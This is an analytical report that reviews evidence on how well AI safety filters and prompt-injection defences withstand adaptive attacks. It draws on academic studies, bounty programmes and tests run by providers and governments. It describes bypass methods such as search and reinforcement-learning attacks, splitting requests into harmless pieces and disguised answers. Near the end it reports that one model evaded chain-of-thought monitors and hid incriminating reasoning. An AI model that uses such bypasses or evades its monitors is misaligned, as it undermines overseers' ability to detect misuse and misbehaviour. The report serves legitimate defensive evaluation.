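The 1 per cent figure for Spotlighting comes from combining it with Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same fixed attack succeeded 28 per cent of the time with Spotlighting and 30 per cent without it, so Spotlighting hardly helped even against a known attack.

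A fixed test can fail to show whether a defence works. The fixed injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who used it to test a worthless filter on that model would have measured an attack success rate of zero and could have credited the filter.

Meta SecAlign gives the clearest measure of the generalisation gap because it is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers also tested. The retraining reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 35 to 5 per cent (the model's developers reported 2 per cent), but the search attack's only from 100 to 96 per cent. It did slow the attacker, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

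PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39 per cent of harmless tasks with it, compared with 74 per cent without it. A filter that blocks a lot of ordinary material will also block some attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its added resistance if a developer reduced its false alarms to an acceptable level.

They also conclude that prompting defences add no robustness to the underlying model. This fits most of the table, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success from 75 to 47 per cent. That difference is large for a test on 80 scenarios. However, the researchers ran the search only once per scenario and note that results vary a lot between runs, so the test would need repeating before anyone relied on this result.

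The four defences outside AgentDojo did no better. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded every time against StruQ. In the Data Sentinel test, the attacker had to make the model do a different task from the user's without triggering the detector. The model did the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence.

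Nasr and colleagues looked through the strategies that the search had found and noticed none that was completely new. The attacks adapted known techniques, such as disguises, unusual formats and other languages, to a particular defence and task.

### People and programs as attackers

The human competition offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. Participants wrote injections in a web page and watched the assistant's reasoning and actions as it processed them. They did not know which defence, if any, was active.

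In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the participants as a group succeeded in 100 per cent and the search in 69 per cent. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the search beat the other two. A skilled person and a good program were therefore about equally effective.

The competition also produced success rates per submission, which can give a very different impression. On one MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4 per cent with it, a reduction of 96 per cent. But if each submission has an independent 0.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker needs only about 173 submissions for an even chance of at least one success.

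These rates are also poor evidence about the defences. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 per cent of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3 per cent without it. A filter that only blocks text can hardly make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part in each challenge and what they had already learned.

### How far the results apply to a provider

The attackers in this study had advantages that an outsider may lack: the filters' confidence scores, plenty of computing power and, for the reinforcement-learning attack, a description of the defence.

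The search could use 800 queries but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, so the large budget matters less than it might seem. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. A person could type that many in an afternoon, but would have to choose what to try next as well as the program does.

The results are also hard to compare because the benchmarks define success differently. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a set phrase, while an attack on Circuit Breakers had to obtain harmful content. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the 12 defences by their results. Comparisons among the eight defences in the AgentDojo table are safer because they faced the same benchmark, although the researchers left out some injection tasks for Protect AI because its filter made them impossible.

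A provider is also unlikely to rely on a single defence. The researchers report that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters, but they give no separate success rates for those combinations, though the table does include some pairs. Attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign alone in 96 per cent of scenarios, against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71 per cent, and against Meta SecAlign with PIGuard in 64 per cent. In the jailbreak tests by Chu and colleagues, all eight defences together reduced TAP's success rate from 65 to 19 per cent, while the best single defence reduced it to 35 per cent. Combining defences helps, but it did not stop the more varied attacks. Neither study included account bans or log monitoring.

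The study also left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the assistant's plan before it reads the data. Its conclusions therefore apply to defences that try to recognise or resist hostile text, not to those that limit what the text can do.

### Why training on fixed examples falls short

Suppose a developer trains a model $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers. The loss $L$ measures how far the model's response is from the desired response $y$. If the developer uses a fixed collection of attacks, in which $a(x)$ is the attacked version of the input $x$, training looks for

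$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,L\big(f_\theta(a(x)),\,y\big).$$

The model can reduce this loss by using any feature that distinguishes the collected attacks from ordinary text. If most of the attacks contain commands in a certain style, the model can do well by detecting that style. The loss does not penalise it for missing an attack that has the same aim but is written differently.

The alternative is to search for new attacks while training. At each step, a program looks for the version of the input that does most damage to the model as it currently stands, and the developer trains the model on that version:

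$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\max_{\tilde x\in B(x)}L\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),\,y\big).$$

When training includes a search for new attacks on the current model, the search can drop any attack style the model starts to rely on, so the model has to find something more dependable. Nasr and colleagues report that in image recognition, only this kind of training produced meaningful robustness, while training on fixed or weak attacks soon failed against adaptive ones.

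Even then, the robustness extended only to the attacks the search covered during training. This is a minor limitation for images if the developer cares about small changes to pixel values, because $B(x)$ can include all of them. For text, no comparable set contains every way to phrase a harmful instruction. The search also can't check every member of a large set, so in practice the model learns from the attacks the search happens to find.

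Data Sentinel illustrates the limitation. Its developers trained the detector against an attacker that adapted during training. In their own tests, which included some attacks from a search that used the model's internals, it caught almost every attack. The reinforcement-learning attack still got past it. The detector stopped nearly everything at first, but midway through its own training the attacking model found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly improved them. The successful attack kept the expected form of the answer but changed the meaning of the terms in the task, which the detector's training had evidently not covered.

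*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation of why defences miss new injections. Most defences decide whether a piece of retrieved text is an attack from features such as its wording, its layout or the way a test model reacts to it. An attacker whose text is blocked can keep the same goal and rewrite the text until its features no longer trigger the defence. These defences do not check whether the assistant's next action serves the user's request, which stays the same however the attacker rewrites the text.

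They add that an adaptive attacker used in training can produce attacks with too little variety. If the attacking model finds one kind of disguise that works, it earns the most reward by repeating it. The developer then collects thousands of attacks that train the defence against only that kind of disguise.

Their own defence, RETA, tries to correct both problems. The assistant reasons about whether each action follows from the user's task, and the attacking model earns extra reward in training for strategies not found in earlier attacks. In tests by its developers, none of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10 per cent of the time, and the average success rates for two models were 2.92 and 3.75 per cent. These results are much better than those of the 12 older defences, but other researchers have yet to attack RETA with their own methods. The approach also doesn't transfer directly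 to jailbreaks, where the user's request is itself the attack.

### Later tests of the gap

Before they built RETA, He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences. For each defence, they took the highest success rate among the fixed attacks and the highest among the adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these rates averaged 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

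These gaps are smaller than those in the AgentDojo table and harder to interpret. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but to save computing time, the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable. A rate of 41.8 per cent on those 40 could correspond to a much lower rate on all 420. An adaptive attacker can always start with the fixed prompts, so on the same cases the strongest adaptive attack should succeed at least as often as the fixed ones, but this comparison doesn't show how much more often.

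Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests language models against attacks by other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacker could see earlier replies and change its approach, while the defending model treated each message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0 to 1 per cent of the time on the first message and 8.3 to 19.0 per cent within 15 rounds.

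Persistence alone might explain much of this increase. If each message had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 messages would succeed in $1-0.99^{15}$, or about 14 per cent, of cases. To reach 19 per cent, each message would need a chance of only about 1.4 per cent. The result shows that a test with one message greatly underestimates the risk from a persistent attacker, but it doesn't show how much the attacker gained by adapting. A control group that sent 15 unrelated attacks would help to separate the effect of adaptation from that of persistence.

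The benchmark also shows why an average can mislead a provider. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, at 8.3 and 11.1 per cent, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7 per cent against GPT-5.4. An attacker who knows of the weak scenario has no reason to try the others. The number of published transcripts implies about 15 runs per model in each scenario, so the two rates correspond to roughly nine successes and one. With so few runs the exact rates are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

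Another recent detector, LADE, learns from plain harmful requests and harmless ones, without using any attacks. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible first tokens of its reply. They found the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two kinds of request. If the probabilities for a new prompt are close to those for known harmful requests, LADE blocks the prompt before the model answers.

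The researchers tested it on jailbreaks optimised against each model or copied from a standard template. They report the number of harmful answers, not a percentage, and the number of prompts differs between methods. The following results are for Gemma-7B-it, a small open model from Google.

| Attack method | Prompts | Harmful answers, no defence | Harmful answers, LADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50 | 27 | 0 |
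| LIAR | 104 | 87 | 3 |
| PAIR | 50 | 39 | 8 |
| DeepInception | 50 | 42 | 27 |
| AutoDAN | 50 | 42 | 41 |

LADE stopped every GCG prompt but almost no AutoDAN prompts. On another small model, Mistral-7B, it reduced harmful answers to AutoDAN from 45 to 2. A result for one attack on one model is therefore weak evidence of how a defence will perform against a different attack, or even against the same attack on a different model. In the earlier comparison, Prompt-Guard completely stopped AutoDAN and other template-based methods. PAIR largely got past Prompt-Guard but did much worse against LADE. Two detectors that rely on different evidence may each catch some attacks that the other misses.

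The published count for LADE against PAIR on Llama-3-8B looks odd. PAIR produced 5 harmful answers without a defence and 11 with LADE, but a detector that only blocks prompts can't add harmful answers. In a separate comparison, LADE missed 22 per cent of PAIR prompts for this model, or 11 out of 50. The published count may therefore include prompts that LADE missed but the model would have refused, which would make LADE look somewhat worse than it is.

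### A filter that withstood its own test

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which uses a general-purpose language model, rather than a classifier trained on examples, to check whether retrieved data contains an injected instruction. If the model finds one, it quotes the instruction, and ordinary software deletes it from the data before the assistant continues.

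With GPT-4.1 as both the assistant and the PromptArmor filter, none of four fixed attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. Without the filter, at least one of them succeeded in 54.53 per cent of cases. The researchers then used AgentVigil, an automated method, to develop attack templates against the protected assistant, and tested the five best. At least one of these succeeded in 0.34 per cent of cases with PromptArmor and 36.99 per cent without it. PromptArmor wrongly flagged 0.70 per cent of clean data in this test.

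This filter could plausibly generalise better than the ones that failed, because a large model can compare a suspicious sentence with the user's request and depends less on familiar wording. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked are small models related to BERT, trained on known injections. Model size mattered a great deal in the PromptArmor tests. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, flagged 62.57 per cent of clean data by mistake. When it reasoned before answering, it missed 75.71 per cent of attacks instead. Qwen3-32B came close to GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5, an older model, missed 60.24 per cent of attacks. That fell to 15.74 per cent when the researchers added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions.

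However, the adaptive test was much narrower than the search that defeated other defences. AgentVigil produced templates for use across many tasks, and Shi and colleagues tested only the best five. Nasr and colleagues' search attack wrote separate text for each scenario and could make up to 800 attempts. They name the PromptArmor paper among those whose optimised attacks were typically not designed for the defence being tested, but they did not attack PromptArmor themselves.

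The templates developed against PromptArmor were also weaker against an assistant with no defence. They succeeded in 36.99 per cent of cases, compared with 70.48 per cent for templates that AgentVigil had developed without the filter. The published results fit two explanations. An injection may have to become less forceful to escape a good filter, which would be an advantage for the defender. Or the search may have made little progress because it had so few successes to learn from, in which case a better search might do much more damage.

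PromptArmor therefore deserves more confidence than a filter tested only against fixed attacks, but its 0.34 per cent result comes from one attack method and one model.

### What a failed attack can show

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. After 800 failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that $p$ is below about 0.37 per cent. At a success rate of 0.3 per cent, which is below that limit, an attacker would still have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,000 attempts.

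A real search gives weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because its attempts are not independent. Each candidate is based on earlier ones, so a search that starts with a poor idea may use hundreds of queries on variations of it. The search in the 12-defence study usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so eight separate runs of 100 queries, each started from scratch, would probably reveal more than one run of 800.

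The figure also applies only to the attacker tested. In the multi-round benchmark, Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks with three attacking models as with the best single one. A guarantee such as RobEn's has neither problem, but only for the family of typos it covers.

A failed attack is more useful for comparing systems. If the same attacker with the same budget succeeds against one system and fails against another, the second is harder to break in at least that way. When both attacks succeed, the systems can still be compared by the number of queries needed. Without added defences, the median successful search took 13 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 on GPT-5 Mini. These medians exclude scenarios in which the search failed, so they understate the difference.

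A failed attack is informative only if the attacker made a serious attempt. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defence, and they urge developers to try to break their own defence by hand, because nobody knows its weak points better. They also ask developers to publish their code and make the system easy for others to query. A company may have good reasons to keep its filter private, but then outsiders can't check its claims as thoroughly.

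The problems in the studies above suggest further requirements for testing defences. Testers should run fixed and adaptive attacks on the same cases and allow both the same number of attempts, so that readers can tell whether an attack succeeded more often because it adapted or because it had more tries. They should also test the model without the defence, since it may already resist some of the attacks, and report how many harmless tasks the defended system still completes.

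Someone also has to check the attacks scored as successful, because automated attackers learn to produce whatever the scoring program rewards. In the StruQ tests, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore verified their successful attacks by hand.

They also warn developers against treating resistance to their attacks as the goal. A developer who trains a model until it resists the published search has added more known attacks to its training examples, but the next attacker can use a different search.

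## What safeguards do providers run, and how have they held up?

Research tests of filters usually contain many harmful prompts, but a provider's filter has to find a few attacks among millions of harmless requests. Even a low rate of false alarms therefore affects far more customers than attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI filter in stages partly for this reason and partly because running a good filter on every request is expensive.

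### Few attacks, many false alarms

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter flags 95 per cent of the malicious requests and 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. The filter then flags 95 malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 500 is malicious.

Blocking everything the filter flags would stop 95 malicious requests but also turn away 50,000 harmless ones. The provider can instead send the flagged requests to a second filter. If this filter catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests it receives and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones, the system blocks about 90 malicious requests and 1,000 harmless ones. The second filter can be slow and expensive because it runs on only 0.5 per cent of the traffic.

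If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the shares of malicious requests that the two filters catch, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are their false-alarm rates, the system blocks

$$100\,t_1t_2\ \text{malicious requests and about}\ 10^7 f_1f_2\ \text{harmless ones.}$$

Multiplying the rates assumes that the filters make mistakes independently, but two filters trained on similar examples probably don't. A chemistry student's question that sets off one filter is more likely than an average question to set off the other. If the second filter wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the harmless requests it received, the system would block 10,000 harmless requests instead of 1,000.

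Adding a stage also lets a few more attacks through, because the second filter checks only the requests that the first one flags. The provider can compensate by making the first filter more sensitive, since a false alarm there leads only to another check. But the 95 per cent rates apply to a fixed mix of attacks, and an attacker who finds one prompt that passes the first filter can use it repeatedly.

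### Anthropic's first system

The best-documented filters from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains them. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable, and use it to generate many artificial examples. They vary these examples and add many harmless texts to reduce false alarms. If a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

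The 2025 system had an input filter and an output filter. The output filter checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it midway. It was meant to catch harmful content however the attacker had obtained it. The input filter checked the prompt and was meant to catch attempts to trick the output filter.

The system added 23 per cent to computing costs and refused 0.38 per cent of live traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the added expense and the refusals limited its use.

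They also found that an attacker could split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. The output filter did not receive the prompt, so it could miss disguised answers.

These attacks make the model less accurate, because it has to do extra work to handle the disguise. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but only 32.3 and 49 per cent under two attacks of this kind. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive wrong instructions. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the large difference between the two scores suggests a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

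### A filter that reads both sides

The 2026 system replaces the two filters with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then keeps checking as the model writes. The initial version used 50 per cent more compute than the old system.

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of the main one. It checked all traffic and passed on about 10 per cent. Total computation fell by a factor of 5.4, but updating the main classifier alone would have cut it by a factor of 3. The small classifier accounted for about 77 per cent of the remaining computation.

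They therefore replaced it with a probe, which costs little because it uses internal activity that the chat model produces anyway. At each token $t$, the probe calculates

$$p_t=\sigma(W^\top\psi_t+b),$$

where $\psi_t$ is a list of numbers describing the model's internal state, $W$ and $b$ are values learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability of harm. For a 27-billion-parameter open model, this takes about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

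Training the probe is difficult because each example has only one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to classify the answer as it is being generated. Many harmful answers begin with harmless sentences, so labeling every token of a harmful exchange as harmful would train the probe to flag ordinary openings.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe's score for harm is highest. They average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weight each position in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. A harmless opening to a harmful exchange then has little influence. The weighting also heavily penalises confident false alarms in harmless exchanges, which is appropriate because a single alarm cuts off the answer.

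When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final score combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The company tested this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without letting it affect users. The probe sent 5.5 per cent of requests on for a second check, and the full system would have refused 0.05 per cent of all requests.

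The independence assumption matters here too. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. However, the test was static, and the researchers chose each combination's weights on the same data.

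### What bounty hunters found

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks. Each tester had to find one method that got detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Language models graded the answers, and an answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack high-risk if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

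The table compares four systems. The old one is a rebuilt version of the 2025 system, and its cost is set to 100.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Computing cost | Live traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
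| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

Cost fell very sharply, while the refusal rate fell less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05 per cent with the original 2025 system's 0.38 per cent, but their rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement doesn't come from the new design.

The evidence on security is weaker because the testers found so few high-risk attacks. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 such attacks on average, and one or none would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Combining the three newer systems strengthens the case for reading prompt and answer together. Testers found eight high-risk attacks on them in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old system. But the systems protected different models, and the company changed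 the questions and the payments between rounds.

Cunningham and colleagues say that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning an attack that worked on all eight questions. Sharma and colleagues defined a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on most questions in a field. The one high-risk attack on the final system got answers to at least six of the eight questions, so it arguably meets Sharma and colleagues' definition.

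Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, about what 43 people would work in a week. The person who found the high-risk attack needed 30 hours. The testing was serious by the standards of published research, but small compared with the effort attackers may put into a public service over a year.

In the bounty for the version with a small and a large classifier, no participant found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty therefore measured only what its participants could do with the time and payment on offer.

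### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government placed both under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

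The suspension concerned safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its own tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If those results hold, the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but others can check the claim because several of the models it names are publicly available.

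The explanation depends on what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets its cybersecurity filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 1, real danger starts at 0.7, and the filter blocks everything above 0.3. An attacker then has to lower a dangerous request's score by at least 0.4. A weaker disguise can only get harmless or doubtful requests past the filter. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass fell within this margin, which it had made much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

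Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only the attack the classifier was built for, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block new ones. The classifier blocks harmless programming work more often, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also reported, but Anthropic doesn't say how much more often.

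It does say that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and considered both very strong. It also said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. This was weak evidence because the public had had access to the model for only about three days, although expert testers had continued to work on it.

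The dispute over the bypass was partly about how to judge its severity. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on four things that an attack success rate doesn't directly measure: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it.

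### Three Claude models under the same attacks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an outside study, compared three Claude models on a much wider range of harms. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults and fraud to cybersecurity and child safety. An uncensored open model acted as the attacker and used two methods on each request. TAP, described earlier, repeatedly rewrites the request with a language model, in this case by searching a tree of possible prompts. PAP rewords the request once with a persuasive justification, without adapting to the reply.

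Each model therefore faced 15,652 attempts. An attempt was one method applied to one request, so a single TAP attempt could include many prompts. Five judge models, each from a different company, assessed the apparent successes, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four rated the answer harmful. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
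|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, both methods | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Successful TAP attempts | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Successful PAP attempts | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Attempts that received a reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| TAP successes among attempts with a reply | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| PAP successes among attempts with a reply | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

The attack success rate fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled in Fable 5.1, a minor update. By this measure, a newer version is not always as safe as the one before it.

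The combined rates understate how many requests an attacker could get answered, because they count each request twice, once for each method. For Fable 5.1, the two methods succeeded 685 and 597 times. Between 8.8 and 16.4 per cent of the requests got a harmful answer at least once, depending on how many requests both methods succeeded on. The range is 8.5 to 11.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 5.0 to 5.4 per cent for Fable 5.

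Much of Fable 5's advantage against TAP came from not replying. Among attempts that received a reply, TAP succeeded almost as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Either the model or a filter in front of it could have withheld the missing replies. Which one it was hardly matters to an attacker, but Fable 5's low attack success rate may partly reflect a greater tendency to turn users away. Missing replies don't explain the PAP results, where the differences remain large among attempts that received a reply.

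Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a different attacking model, so a better or more persuasive attacker could explain part of the increase. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised the success of both methods about equally, and that the TAP gap disappears among attempts that received a reply. But in the study's results that gap only shrinks, to 12.07 against 9.74 per cent. Franco defends the direction of the change but not its exact size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the increase came from the change of attacker.

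Fable 5 had the lowest rate however many judges had to agree. Fable 5.1 had the highest rate when at least three had to agree, and Opus 4.8 had the highest when one or two were enough.

The changes also differed between categories, so one overall rate can't show that an update has strengthened some defences and weakened others. On cybersecurity requests, attacks succeeded 9.24 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28 per cent against Fable 5 and 1.17 per cent against Fable 5.1. On child-safety requests, however, TAP's success rate fell from about 10 per cent against Fable 5 to about 5 per cent against Fable 5.1. On requests about psychological manipulation, attacks succeeded 45.6 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1.

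Franco also tried fixed disguises, such as ciphers, text encodings and standard role-play templates, on the two older models. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 0.17 per cent succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent against Fable 5. The attacks that still worked mostly used ordinary language to put the request in a new context, and a typo-robust encoding doesn't address that kind of attack.

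### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. Cunningham and colleagues report that a fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns biology, and if it does, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack instead. Because a topic is easier to recognise than an intention, a topic filter can be simple and still miss little. But it also sends harmless biology questions, such as those from students, to the second stage, and an attacker may get past it by hiding the subject.

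OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of safeguards against cyber misuse: the company trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers around it, and searches its records afterwards for abuse. It has strengthened these layers with each model since February 2026, when it first treated a model as highly capable at hacking. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity and used automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks that the filters had missed.

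GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI focused its safeguards on the model's own refusals and on monitoring that connects several conversations. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts considered risky. OpenAI warned that the checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

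In the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives reasons to read such comparisons carefully. Its fixed jailbreak tests use prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. The tests may also overstate Astra's robustness, since a prompt aimed at one model often works less well on another. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise its training attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training.

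A second test is closer to a real attack because the attacker talks to the model over several turns, reacts to its answers and gets a set number of attempts. The model passes only if every attempt fails, so allowing more attempts makes the test harder. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

Both tests ran on the model alone, without the production classifiers. An attacker who got past Astra's training would still have to get past those classifiers, so the results probably overstate how easily an outsider could misuse the service, but they don't show by how much.

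The system card reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of prompt injections hidden in outside material in OpenAI's automated tests, up from 96.23 per cent. It also reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, which used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5 per cent of scenarios against Astra and 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

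The difference in the number of attempts explains only part of the gap between the two tests. If each injection had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1 per cent of the time. Gray Swan's attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted them to Astra might succeed more than 8.5 per cent of the time.

One of OpenAI's safeguards became weaker with the release of Astra. The company monitors the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working on a problem, for signs of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. The monitors are mainly meant to detect misbehaviour by the model, not its user, but the result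 shows that a better model can make an existing monitor less reliable.

### Outside tests of OpenAI's safeguards

The most informative outside tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation. In May 2025, it began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes this as a continuing collaboration that isn't tied to any single launch.

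In spring 2026, AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, says AISI's red team, which plays the attacker, needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. This may be the same test. The report also describes an attack on an unnamed system, in which a custom program sent thousands of prompts until the system gave dangerous instructions it had at first refused to give.

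A small expert team got past GPT-5.5's combined filters and training in six hours. OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards, so that figure doesn't apply to Astra.

### Google and Microsoft

This report covers much less public evidence on Google's safeguards. Google and Microsoft document the codes and severity levels their filters can return, but these don't show how often a filter misses an attack. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) lists Google DeepMind among the developers that had promised layered defences like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The analyst firm Futurum Group reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that Google keeps the version of Gemini 3.8 Flash with the strongest hacking abilities behind a separate access tier.

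Nasr and colleagues used adaptive prompt injection attacks to test Model Armor, a commercial filter separate from Google's own safeguards, so their results don't show how well those safeguards stop jailbreaks.

### How long an expert needs

UK AISI has also compared systems from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered forbidden questions about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

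AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack against the earlier system, but more than seven hours to attack the later one, which required a new method. The later attack took about 40 times as long and worked about as well as the earlier one.

This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it covers only two systems and doesn't establish a general trend. The times also apply to well-practiced experts. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop such an attack, though a novice could skip that work by obtaining a finished one.

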